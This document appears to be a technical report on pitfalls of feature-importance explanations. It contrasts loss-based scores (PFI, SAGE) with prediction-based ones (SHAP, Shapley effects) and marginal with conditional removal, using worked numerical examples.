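# Pitfalls of Feature-Importance Explanations: Loss or Prediction, Marginal or Conditional

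## What a feature-importance score measures

Feature-importance techniques in machine learning score each input of a predictive model by how much it matters. Practitioners use the scores to check models and remove useless inputs. Scientists use them to learn about whatever the data describe, which is riskier. There is no single agreed quantity that "importance" refers to, and two respectable techniques can rank the same model's inputs differently.

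Two standard techniques can rank the inputs of the same model differently. Permutation feature importance (PFI) shuffles the values of one input at a time and records how much worse the model gets. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, splits each prediction into contributions from the inputs and ranks each input by the average size of its contributions. *TraceSQL* (2026) studies a model that judges whether automatically written database queries answer the questions behind them. The input that records whether a query uses DISTINCT, a keyword that drops duplicate rows, ranks first by PFI and fourth by SHAP. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with a model of daily bike rentals. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Kishore and Navaneethan,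 2026) reports a much wider gap, with high blood pressure first of twelve inputs by SHAP and last by PFI, although the paper's correlation figures conflict with one another, so the case deserves some caution.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 of them had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Of the 25, 24 accepted that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable. They were concerned when methods picked different top inputs, ranked them in a different order, or gave the same input's contribution opposite signs. In a follow-up survey, 86% of the responses amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as sticking with a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve the conflict.

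Disagreements between importance scores are hard to explain partly because several things usually differ at once. In *Predicting mood swings in women of reproductive age using machine learning*, fast-food consumption stands out under SHAP but is minor under PFI. The paper suggests four reasons. PFI measures a drop in performance while SHAP measures contributions to single predictions, correlated inputs dilute PFI, PFI was computed class by class but SHAP over everyone, and some of the test groups were small. All four are plausible, and telling them apart requires a few terms.

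### Models, losses and data

A supervised model is a function $f$ that an algorithm learns from examples. Each example pairs a list of features $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, with a target $y$, the outcome to predict. A loss function $L(y, f(x))$ measures how bad one prediction is. For numerical targets the usual choice is the squared error $(y - f(x))^2$; for classes it is often cross-entropy, which grows steeply as the model puts less probability on the class that turns out to be right. The average loss over the whole population is the risk:

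$$\mathcal{R}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f(X))\right]$$

Capital letters stand for random quantities and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over them. Analysts don't have data on the whole population, so they estimate the risk by averaging the loss over a dataset. It matters a good deal whether they use the training data, which the algorithm learned from, or the test data, which it never saw. A model overfits when it has fitted chance patterns in the training data that do not recur elsewhere, so its loss is much higher on the test data than on the training data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a simulated target, $Y = X_1^2 + X_2 - 5X_1X_2$ plus noise. A random forest (many decision trees whose predictions are combined) did well on the training data and far worse on the test data. A linear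 model did badly on both because the formula is not linear, and a support vector machine did well on both.

Any importance score built from errors depends on the dataset used to compute those errors. If the forest uses a feature only to memorise noise, that feature can look valuable on training data and worthless on test data, even though the model is the same.

Two features are dependent when knowing one changes which values of the other to expect, as with height and weight. Analysts often check for dependence with the Pearson correlation, which measures only linear relations. Let $X_1$ take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let $X_2 = X_1^2$. Then $X_1$ determines $X_2$ completely, yet their correlation is zero because $X_2$ is equally high at both ends of $X_1$. Molnar and colleagues ran two tests on a pair of strongly dependent features with near-zero correlation. The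 Pearson test found no significant correlation, but a test based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects nonlinear relations, rejected independence. The researchers advise using at least one such measure alongside the correlation. This matters for importance scores because one of the choices below makes a difference only when features are dependent.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

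A local score helps explain a single prediction, such as a loan applicant's 30% chance of default. A global score describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. SHAP values are local. For one applicant, SHAP might assign +8 percentage points to a missed payment and −3 to a long employment record, and the same feature can raise one person's prediction and lower another's. To get a global ranking, people average the absolute size of each feature's SHAP values over many predictions, because positive and negative values would otherwise largely cancel. PFI and SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) produce global scores directly. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced SAGE in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*.

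Averaging absolute SHAP values over a dataset gives a global importance score but does not change the units. Comparing R packages in *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) note that mean absolute SHAP values summarise importance on the scale of the model's output, while PFI and SAGE summarise it through changes in loss. Two bar charts in the same format, both titled "global feature importance", can therefore measure different things. Computing PFI and SAGE requires the true outcomes $y$, but computing SHAP values does not.

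### Taking a feature away from a model that needs it

Many of these scores are based on how the model would behave without a given feature. But $f$ is a function of all $d$ features, so it has no output when one is missing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. Whoever computes the score therefore needs a convention for filling in the missing value, which the model itself does not supply.

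The crudest way to remove a feature is to replace its value with zero. This works badly for many features. A zero in the blood-pressure column, for example, means a blood pressure of zero, not an unknown one. Other methods substitute a default value, such as the feature's mean or a grey pixel, or blur part of an image. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) requires that the output depend only on the features kept, and that it equal the original model's output when every feature is kept. Blurring fails the first requirement because something as large as a mountain remains visible and can still affect the model's output.

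Another method, LOCO (leave one covariate out), trains a new model without the feature and records the rise in loss. This removes the feature more cleanly than any stand-in value does, but the result compares two models and no longer strictly describes the original. The new model may rely on other features in ways the original never did.

For tabular data, the usual convention is to replace the removed feature with values from the data and average over many such replacements. There are two ways to draw these values. Suppose a model uses age and years of work experience, and the applicant is 22. Marginal removal of experience draws values from all applicants regardless of age, so some replacements pair an age of 22 with 35 years at work. Conditional removal draws only from the experience of 22-year-olds. Marginal removal therefore runs the model on people who cannot exist, while with conditional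 removal, age still provides part of the information that experience would have given. Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe in their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two agree only when the features are mutually independent. Strictly, independence guarantees agreement, but a particular model can give matching answers by chance without it.

### Three choices behind 26 methods

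In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues showed that three choices define each of 26 published explanation methods: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises the results. The choices are independent, so Covert and colleagues could combine them differently to build more than 60 new methods.

The removal conventions are those described in the last few paragraphs. The model behaviour a method tracks as features are removed or added can be the model's output for one input, the loss on that input, or the average loss over a dataset. Calculating either loss requires the true outcomes. A few methods instead track the difference between the model's output on partial information and its output on full information. This difference resembles a loss, but calculating it doesn't require the true outcome.

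With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets to keep or remove, over a million for 20 features. That is too many to examine individually, so a summary is necessary. One simple summary is the change when a single feature is removed from the full set, which is what PFI measures. Another is the change when a single feature is added to the empty set. The Shapley value uses all the subsets.

This report focuses on how features are removed and which model behaviour is measured. The summary technique also affects rankings, and comparing SHAP with PFI changes all three, but readers can usually identify the technique from a method's name. The name "SHAP" does not specify how the analyst removed features, and a chart of "feature importance" often does not show whether the scores depend on the model's errors.

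### The Shapley value

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed this value in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn a joint payoff and need a fair way to divide it. In machine learning the features are the players. A value function $v$ gives each subset $S$ of features a number $v(S)$, for instance the model's average output for one house when only the features in $S$ are available. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in $v$ when $i$ joins, averaged over all the orders in which the features could arrive:

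$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of the $d!$ possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The features in $S$ can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways, and the ones after $i$ in $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways.

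Take a model that predicts house prices from floor area and district. For one particular house, in thousands of euros:

| Features available | Average prediction $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 200 |
| floor area | 260 |
| district | 230 |
| both | 310 |

If floor area is added first, it contributes 60 and district then contributes 50. If district is added first, it contributes 30 and floor area then contributes 80. Averaging the two orders gives floor area (60 + 80)/2 = 70 and district (50 + 30)/2 = 40. These scores sum to 110, the difference between this house's prediction of 310 and the average prediction of 200. The simpler summaries do not sum to 110. Removing each feature from the full set gives 80 and 50, a total of 130, and adding each to the empty set gives 60 and 30, a total of 90.

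Efficiency is one of the properties, or axioms, that single out the Shapley value. It means that the shares add up to the difference in $v$ between having all the features and having none. Symmetry means that two features that add the same amount to every subset get equal shares. The dummy axiom gives a share of zero to a feature that never changes $v$. Additivity means that the shares for the sum of two games are the sums of the shares for each game. Because of additivity, SAGE values equal the average, over the dataset, of Shapley values for the loss on single examples. The last property is that a feature's share depends only on what that feature adds to each subset. Covert and colleagues remark that uniqueness can be proved from fewer properties. Without efficiency, though, other values also qualify, such as the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every subset, whereas Shapley's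 formula gives equal weight to every order of adding the features.

Using all the subsets matters most when features work together. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two independent fair coins and a target that is 1 when exactly one of them shows heads. Let $v(S)$ be the reduction in average squared error that the features in $S$ make possible. With no coins or one, the best prediction is 0.5 and the error is 0.25. With both, the error is zero, so $v$ is 0.25 for the pair and 0 for every smaller subset. Scoring each coin by the effect of adding it to the empty set gives both coins 0. Scoring each by the effect of removing it from the pair gives both 0.25, which adds up to 0.5 when there was only 0.25 to explain. The Shapley value gives each coin 0.125. Redundant features cause the reverse problem. If two features are identical, retraining without one of them does not increase the error,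 so a leave-one-out comparison scores both as unimportant, as Covert and colleagues point out in the SAGE paper.

All of these axioms govern how $v$ is divided and place no condition on how it was chosen. Two analysts can compute exact Shapley values for the same model and the same house and still disagree, because one filled the gaps marginally and the other conditionally. Both sets of values will satisfy every axiom. Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. This seems right, although the uniqueness theorem gets much more attention.

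### Where the four scores sit

SHAP and SAGE each come in two versions because each was defined with conditional removal and then approximated with marginal removal. To make SHAP practical to calculate, Lundberg and Lee offered the assumption that features are independent, under which conditional removal becomes marginal removal. Covert and colleagues note in *Explaining by Removing* that marginal removal is the default in the SHAP software. SAGE's sampling algorithm also draws from the marginal distribution, and its developers acknowledge that this shifts the scores towards the model's mechanism and away from the information each feature carries. Burk and colleagues now offer marginal and conditional SAGE as separate methods in one package.

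PFI also has a conditional version, conditional feature importance (CFI), which resamples a feature given the values of all the others instead of shuffling it freely. LOCO is not in the grid below because it retrains the model. Switching from PFI to SHAP moved DISTINCT from first to fourth in *TraceSQL*. Such a switch always changes the row (from loss to prediction) and the summary technique, and it also changes the column (from marginal to conditional) if the SHAP values are conditional.

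| | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-based (no true outcomes) | Marginal SHAP: shares of one prediction, with missing features drawn regardless of those kept | Conditional SHAP: shares of one prediction, with missing features drawn to fit those kept |
| Loss-based (true outcomes needed) | PFI: rise in average loss after shuffling one feature<br>Marginal SAGE: shares of the model's total reduction in average loss, with missing features drawn regardless of those kept | CFI: rise in average loss after redrawing one feature to fit all the others<br>Conditional SAGE: shares of the same total reduction, with missing features drawn to fit those kept |

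## Explaining a prediction and explaining a loss

Most prediction-based and loss-based Shapley scores in use are based on one of four value functions. All four start from the restricted model $f_S$, the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are available. When $S$ is empty, $f_\varnothing$ is the model's mean prediction, and when $S$ contains every feature, $f_S$ is $f$ itself.

### Four value functions

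SHAP tracks the output for one case $x$:

$$v_x(S) = f_S(x_S)$$

LossSHAP tracks the error on one case, which brings in the true outcome $y$. Its value function is the loss that the features in $S$ save compared with the mean prediction:

$$v_{x,y}(S) = L(y, f_\varnothing) - L(y, f_S(x_S))$$

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) uses Shapley values of a model's loss to monitor the model after deployment. Covert and colleagues call this use of Shapley values to explain loss LossSHAP in *Explaining by Removing*.

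SAGE tracks the same saving, averaged over the whole population:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f_\varnothing)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f_S(X_S))\right]$$

Shapley effects also track a squared gap, but the gap is between the restricted output and the model's own full output:

$$w(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[(f(X) - f_\varnothing)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[(f(X) - f_S(X_S))^2\right]$$

They come from sensitivity analysis, which studies how the inputs of a function, such as a computer simulation, affect its output. It explains the output itself and has no separate outcome $y$. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, define the value of a set of inputs as the variance it explains, $\mathrm{Var}(f_S(X_S))$. With conditional removal this equals $w(S)$, because the output's variance then splits exactly into a part that the features in $S$ explain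 and a remainder. With marginal removal and dependent features, the two formulas can differ. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, apply the variance formula to both kinds of removal.

In the last three formulas, the first term is the same for every subset. It cancels when we compute the change from adding a feature, so it doesn't affect the scores and only sets the value of the empty set to zero. The minus sign gives helpful features positive scores.

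| Score | True outcomes needed? | The scores sum to | A negative score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | No | This case's prediction minus the mean prediction | The feature lowers this prediction |
| LossSHAP | Yes | The loss of the mean prediction on this case minus the loss of the actual prediction | The feature makes this prediction worse |
| SAGE | Yes | The average loss of the mean prediction minus the average loss of the model | The feature makes predictions worse on average |
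| Shapley effects | No | The variance of the model's output | Cannot occur with conditional removal |

Shapley effects cannot be negative with conditional removal because adding a feature never reduces the variance explained. Dividing them by the total variance makes them sum to one. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) notes that this makes them easy to read as a ranking.

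### One house, two sale prices

The house from the Shapley example had a predicted price of 310 thousand euros, with SHAP values of 70 for floor area and 40 for district. Those values do not depend on what the house eventually sells for. The LossSHAP values do:

| Features available | Prediction | Squared error if it sells for 310 | Squared error if it sells for 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 200 | 12,100 | 1,600 |
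| floor area | 260 | 2,500 | 400 |
| district | 230 | 6,400 | 100 |
| both | 310 | 0 | 4,900 |

If the house sells for 310, floor area gets a LossSHAP value of 8,000 and district gets 4,100, which add up to the whole squared error of the mean prediction. If it sells for 240, the values are −1,800 and −1,500. Either feature alone would have improved on the mean prediction, but together they raise the estimate well above the price, and the error is larger than if the model had ignored both. A negative SHAP value, by contrast, means only that a feature lowered the estimate, which may make the estimate more accurate, as when a house is in a poor district.

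For squared loss there is an exact formula connecting the two scores. By expanding the square, Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees*, split the loss-based score into two parts:

$$\phi_i(v_{x,y}) = 2y\,\phi_i(f_S) - \phi_i(f_S^2)$$

Here $\phi_i(f_S)$ is the ordinary SHAP value and $\phi_i(f_S^2)$ is the Shapley value of the squared restricted prediction. For floor area in this house, the formula gives $140y - 35{,}400$, so floor area helps if the price is above about 253 thousand euros and hurts if it is below. The SHAP values and the sale price are not enough to calculate this, because the squared term needs its own Shapley values. Lundberg and colleagues point out that, in general, no simple adjustment turns the Shapley values of an output into those of a non-linear function of it, such as a loss.

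Some authors leave out the minus sign, so positive values mean larger errors. Lundberg and colleagues, for example, plot Shapley values of the loss itself for a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. They trained the model on one year of records and then ran it on the next three. One feature recorded atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. It lowered the loss at first but gradually came to raise it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the related procedures took. This change appears as an upward trend on their plot, but would appear as a downward trend under SAGE's sign convention.

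### From single cases to a whole dataset

Because of the additivity axiom, SAGE values are the average of LossSHAP values. The SAGE value function is the average of the LossSHAP value function over all cases, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[v_{X,Y}(S)]$. Write $\omega_S$ for the weight that the Shapley formula gives to subset $S$. Then

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S} \omega_S\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\left[v_{X,Y}(S \cup \{i\})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[v_{X,Y}(S)\right]\Big) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{S} \omega_S\,\big(v_{X,Y}(S \cup \{i\}) - v_{X,Y}(S)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_i(v_{X,Y})\right]$$

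The average can move outside the sum because the weights are the same for every case. Averaging keeps the signs, so a feature that reduces error on some cases and increases it on others gets the net amount. Averaging over the two possible house sales gives 3,100 for floor area and 1,300 for district.

Few people would calculate SAGE this way. In the SAGE paper, Covert and colleagues report that explaining every case separately took between a hundred and ten thousand times as many model evaluations as sampling cases and feature orders together. The averaging is still useful when data arrive continuously. For each new case, *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) measures what every feature contributes along one random ordering and blends the results into a running average, so the scores can follow a model that keeps changing.

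SAGE values divide up a model's performance, so analysts can rescale them to familiar measures such as $R^2$, the proportion of the outcome's variance that the model accounts for. With squared loss, if the model's mean output equals the mean outcome, dividing a feature's SAGE value by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ gives that feature's share of $R^2$. The *qshap* software (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) does this kind of calculation for boosted trees, which are sequences of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before.

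The total also depends on the benchmark the model is compared with. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022) divides up the difference between a model's performance and a benchmark in which the outcomes are independent of the features, as if the outcomes had been shuffled among the cases. For squared error, the loss under this benchmark is exactly $\mathrm{Var}(f(X))$ higher than the loss from always using the mean prediction, so the features' contributions add up to that much more. Two loss-based charts for the same model can therefore have different totals and both be correct.

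Ordinary SHAP values can also measure performance if they explain the model's output for the true outcome. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) computes SHAP values for the probability that a classifier gives to each case's true class, then averages the signed values across cases. The averages sum to a gain in accuracy over a baseline. Accuracy here means how often a guess drawn from the model's probabilities is right, and the baseline is the accuracy when the guess is drawn from the probabilities for some other, randomly chosen case.

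### What mean absolute SHAP adds up to

The usual SHAP bar chart shows each feature's mean absolute SHAP value, $\mathbb{E}\,|\phi_i(v_X)|$. With conditional removal, the signed values average to exactly zero for every feature.

Mean absolute SHAP is calculated from the model's predictions, without the outcomes, so it doesn't measure how much each feature contributes to performance. Replacing every outcome in the test data with a random number would make the model's measured performance much worse but leave the SHAP values unchanged.

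It is also not a share of the output's variance. Suppose a model predicts days in hospital. It adds one day for emergency admissions, which are half of all cases, and four days for a complication that affects one patient in twenty. The complication is independent of how patients were admitted. The SHAP values for emergency admission are 0.5 or −0.5. For the complication, they are 3.8 for patients who have it and −0.2 for everyone else.

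| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Complication | 0.38 | 0.76 |

The two scores rank the features in opposite orders. Owen and Prieur note that in an additive model with independent features, each Shapley effect is the variance of that feature's term. Variance squares the deviations, so large, rare effects count for more, and the complication accounts for 75% of the variance in the predictions but only 43% of the combined bar length. The combined length, 0.88, is also not a natural total, since the predictions lie on average only about 0.67 days from their mean.

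Interactions cause another problem, because a feature's own effect and its share of an interaction can cancel inside the absolute value. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures* (2022) shows this with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$. If the features are independent and have mean zero, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1 + x_1x_2$. At $x_2 = -1$ this is zero for every $x_1$, even though the prediction there, $-1 - x_1$, depends on $x_1$. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes the same kind of cancellation between subsets and contrasts it with Shapley effects, where adding features to a subset never reduces the variance it explains.

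*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) objects that the mean absolute value has no theoretical foundation. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) questions using measures of influence to estimate importance at all. By contrast, Lundberg and colleagues report that combining SHAP values across a dataset detects true dependencies with more power than traditional global scores do. The critics are right that no total or axiom singles out the mean absolute value, but it still tells readers how far a feature typically shifts a prediction. It becomes misleading when readers treat it as a percentage of something.

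### The link for squared loss

SAGE values and Shapley effects are closer relatives, and for squared loss the difference between them has an exact form. Assume conditional removal, and let the model's mean output equal the mean outcome. Every restricted model then has that same mean, because averaging conditional averages gives back the overall average. The error of a restricted model is therefore

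$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - f_S)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(Y - f_S) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, f_S) + \mathrm{Var}(f_S)$$

The error of the mean prediction is $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. Subtracting one from the other gives the loss-based value, and the prediction-based value is the variance explained:

$$v(S) = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, f_S) - \mathrm{Var}(f_S), \qquad w(S) = \mathrm{Var}(f_S)$$

$$v(S) - w(S) = 2\left[\mathrm{Cov}(Y, f_S) - \mathrm{Var}(f_S)\right]$$

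The assumption about the means only shortens the algebra. A constant bias adds the same amount to the loss for every subset and cancels.

Since $f_S$ is the conditional average of $f$, $\mathrm{Cov}(f, f_S) = \mathrm{Var}(f_S)$. Substituting this into the gap gives $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y - f, f_S)$, where $Y - f$ is the model's error. The optimal model for squared loss predicts the average outcome given all the features, $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$. Its errors are uncorrelated with every function of the features, so the gap is zero for every subset and the two sets of scores agree for every feature.

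Covert and colleagues prove this agreement in the SAGE paper and say it holds only for the optimal model. In fact, the errors only have to be uncorrelated with each restricted model, which is a slightly weaker condition. For example, let $X$ follow a standard normal distribution and let $Y = X + X^2$. The straight line $f(X) = X + 1$ leaves out the curvature entirely, yet $v$ and $w$ both equal 1. Matching scores therefore don't prove that a model is good, since it can still be far from optimal.

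Another way to write the result shows which way the gap goes. Let $b_S = \mathrm{Cov}(Y, f_S)/\mathrm{Var}(f_S)$, the slope of the best straight line for predicting the outcome from the restricted model. Then

$$v(S) = (2b_S - 1)\,\mathrm{Var}(f_S)$$

A slope of 1 means the restricted predictions are spread out by the right amount, and the two values agree. A slope above 1 means the predictions are not spread out enough, and the loss-based value is larger. At a slope of one half, the predictions are twice as spread out as they should be. However much they vary, they are then no better than the mean prediction, and at lower slopes they are worse.

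### A reversed effect and a useless feature

Two small examples show how much the scores can differ. The features are independent, and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. In the first example, the outcome is $Y = 3X_1 + X_2$, but the model has the wrong sign on $X_1$ and predicts $-3X_1 + X_2$. In the second, the outcome is $Y = 3X_1$, and the model predicts $3X_1 + 2Z$, where $Z$ is unrelated to the outcome.

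| Model | Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Shapley effect | SAGE value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed effect | $X_1$ | 3 | 9 | −27 |
| | $X_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Useless feature | $X_1$ | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| | $Z$ | 2 | 4 | −4 |

In the reversed model, $X_1$ produces 90% of the variance in the predictions and is the only feature that increases the error. Its term in the model has a covariance of −9 with the outcome and a variance of 9, so its loss-based value is $2(-9) - 9 = -27$. The model's average squared error is 36, compared with 10 for always predicting the mean. A correct model, $3X_1 + X_2$, would have exactly the same mean absolute SHAP values and Shapley effects, so all the prediction-based global scores in the table are identical for the two models.

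For $Z$, the covariance with the outcome is zero, so only the variance term remains and the SAGE value is the Shapley effect with the sign reversed. Both values are correct, but an auditor checking whether the model uses a forbidden feature needs the Shapley effect of 4, while a developer deciding whether to drop $Z$ needs the SAGE value of −4.

A single case can hide the harm that $Z$ does. Adding $Z$ after $X_1$ always raises the squared error by 4. But when $Z$ comes first and has the same sign as the outcome, it moves the prediction in the right direction. Averaged over the two orders, the LossSHAP value of $Z$ is 2 in the half of cases where the signs match and −10 in the other half. A positive LossSHAP value for one case can therefore be due to chance, and the harm becomes clear only in the average over many cases, which is −4.

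## Errors from mixing up prediction-based and loss-based scores

People who confuse prediction-based and loss-based scores can make two opposite mistakes. They may keep a feature because it has a high SHAP value, even though it does not help predict the target, or they may see a PFI near zero and wrongly conclude that the model does not rely on the feature. One experiment illustrates both mistakes.

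### A model fitted to noise

Molnar and colleagues simulated 20 independent, uniformly distributed features and a uniformly distributed target unrelated to any of them. The best model for squared error would ignore the features and always predict the target's mean. They instead fitted xgboost, a widely used program for boosted trees, with its default settings. The training set was small, so the model overfitted, using features that happened to be associated with the target in that sample.

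Mean SHAP with marginal removal identified all the features the model used, while PFI on test data showed all 20 to be irrelevant. Both results are correct, because the model's predictions changed with those features but none of the changes improved the predictions on new cases.

A smaller version can be worked out by hand. Let $Z$ be −1 or 1 equally often, and let the outcome have mean zero and no connection with $Z$. In a small training set the two happen to have a covariance of 0.5, so least squares fits the model $f = 0.5Z$. On new data the covariance is zero. With squared loss, the scores for $Z$ are:

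| Score for $Z$ | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PFI | 0.50 | 0 |
| SAGE value | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Mean absolute SHAP is the same in both columns because it doesn't use the outcomes. The two loss-based scores, PFI and SAGE, differ in the test column. Shuffling $Z$ swaps one irrelevant value for another, so the predictions stay equally noisy and PFI is zero. SAGE averages the prediction over the possible values of $Z$ before computing the loss, which removes the noise and lowers the loss. Covert and colleagues note in an appendix to the SAGE paper that permutation tests average over replacement values outside the loss function, whereas SAGE averages inside it. A PFI of zero on test data therefore doesn't show that a feature is harmless, since the model may well perform better without it.

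### Choosing features by their SHAP values

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) collects examples of how scientists use mean absolute SHAP. One study used it to pick the top 20 of 48 features. Another counted features as most significant if their score was at least twice the average. The first rule would keep every feature in the noise model.

Such rules often work acceptably, because a model that predicts well mostly uses features that help it. They are riskiest when there are few data and the model has a lot of capacity to memorise. For example, *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (González, 2026) used 199 mutated protein fragments from tumours and twelve families of models to predict which fragments provoke an immune response. In every model that gave each gene its own weight, the fragment's source gene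 received between 68.7% and 81.7% of the total SHAP value, compared with at most 3.7% in the tree-based models.

González also retrained the models on different sets of features. Removing the gene did not meaningfully worsen them, but removing the HLA allele, the variant of the molecule that displays the fragment on the cell's surface, worsened all twelve model families. When González shuffled the gene labels among the fragments and repeated the SHAP analysis, the shuffled labels received the same share of importance as the real ones. The data contain 173 genes for 199 fragments, so most genes occur only once, and a model with a separate weight for each gene can memorise individual outcomes.

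González treats this as a failure of SHAP, but it is arguably a failure of interpretation, since these models may have put most of their weight on the gene. The shuffled column is still a useful control for anyone reading SHAP values as evidence about the data. Another approach is to discount unstable scores. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives each score a range and ranks features by a pessimistic value from that range. This reduces the importance of uninformative features with many distinct values, but the paper does not claim to remove the whole bias.

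Loss-based Shapley scores are better suited to choosing features but can also lead to the wrong choice. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, use simple counterexamples to argue that the Shapley axioms may work against the aims of feature selection. By analogy, when passengers going the same way share a taxi, the fare depends only on who goes farthest, yet the Shapley value assigns every passenger a share.

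*MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and the outcome is $X_3$ plus noise. $X_1$ and each noise term have variance 1. On their own, the three features explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the outcome's variance, and any set of them explains only as much as its best member. Each feature's Shapley value is the variance it adds, averaged over all orders of adding the features, which gives 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. $X_1$ and $X_2$ together get 39% of the credit, although neither adds anything once $X_3$ is known.

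The ranking can be wrong as well. Suppose features A and B are copies of each other, and the model's loss falls by 10 whether it has one or both. Feature C reduces the loss by a further 4 regardless of the others. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4, so someone choosing the two highest-ranked features would take A and B and reduce the loss by 10, when A and C would reduce it by 14.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features, which undermines their use for feature selection and so for scientific discovery. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), however, say in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* that giving some credit to a proxy is not an error and that the right measure depends on the decision. An analyst deciding whether to pay for another measurement needs to know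 what it adds to the others, while one who wants a cheap substitute needs to know how well the substitute predicts alone.

This position seems more sensible, but it also means that a Shapley ranking is the wrong tool for deciding which features to delete. The direct test is to retrain without the feature and compare losses on new data, making one deletion at a time. Under this test, either A or B could be deleted on its own, but deleting both at once would lose the 10.

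### Why a score near zero cannot clear a model

The opposite mistake, using a loss-based score to find out which features a model relies on, matters most in audits. Suppose one of the 20 features in the noise experiment had been the applicant's ethnicity, and the model happened to use it. Its PFI on test data would still have been around zero, even though two applicants who differed only in ethnicity could have received different predictions. Molnar and colleagues call PFI on test data misleading for this purpose and recommend a prediction-based score such as SHAP importance.

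A feature with zero PFI can still have a large effect on individuals. In the earlier example of a useless feature, the model predicted $3X_1 + 2Z$ for an outcome of $3X_1$. The feature $Z$ moves every prediction up or down by 2, yet its PFI is exactly zero. If $Z$ were a protected attribute, the model would treat people differently without becoming any more accurate. An auditor who looked only at PFI would miss this discrimination, which is about the hardest kind to defend.

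Relevant features can also get a score near zero. A feature may improve some predictions and worsen others, so that the changes in loss cancel. It may also matter a great deal for a few cases but barely change an average over thousands.

A permutation feature importance (PFI) clearly above zero shows that the model uses the feature, because shuffling a feature can change the loss only if it changes some predictions. A PFI near zero does not establish whether the model uses the feature. An auditor can learn more by shuffling the feature and measuring how many predictions change and by how much, which does not require outcome data.

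### Training loss and test loss

PFI computed on training data measures how much the model used a feature to fit those examples, while PFI computed on test data measures how much the feature helps with new ones.

PFI computed on the training data cannot separate what the model has learned from what it has memorised, and the more a model overfits, the more important its useless features appear. It does detect reliance on noise, so it would have caught many of the features that test PFI missed in the noise experiment. It also lets the analyst use all the data for fitting, which matters when there are only a few hundred cases. But an auditor interested in reliance can measure it directly from the predictions.

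Claims about usefulness require loss computed on unseen data. Molnar and colleagues recommend holding out data when there is plenty and using cross-validation, where each part of the data serves in turn as the test set, when there is little. The cross-validation can be repeated if necessary. If the analyst also uses the data to choose the model's settings, that choice needs its own inner split so that the test data don't influence the model. Computing scores on both training and test data can be worthwhile, because a feature with a high score on training data and none on test data shows where the model overfits.

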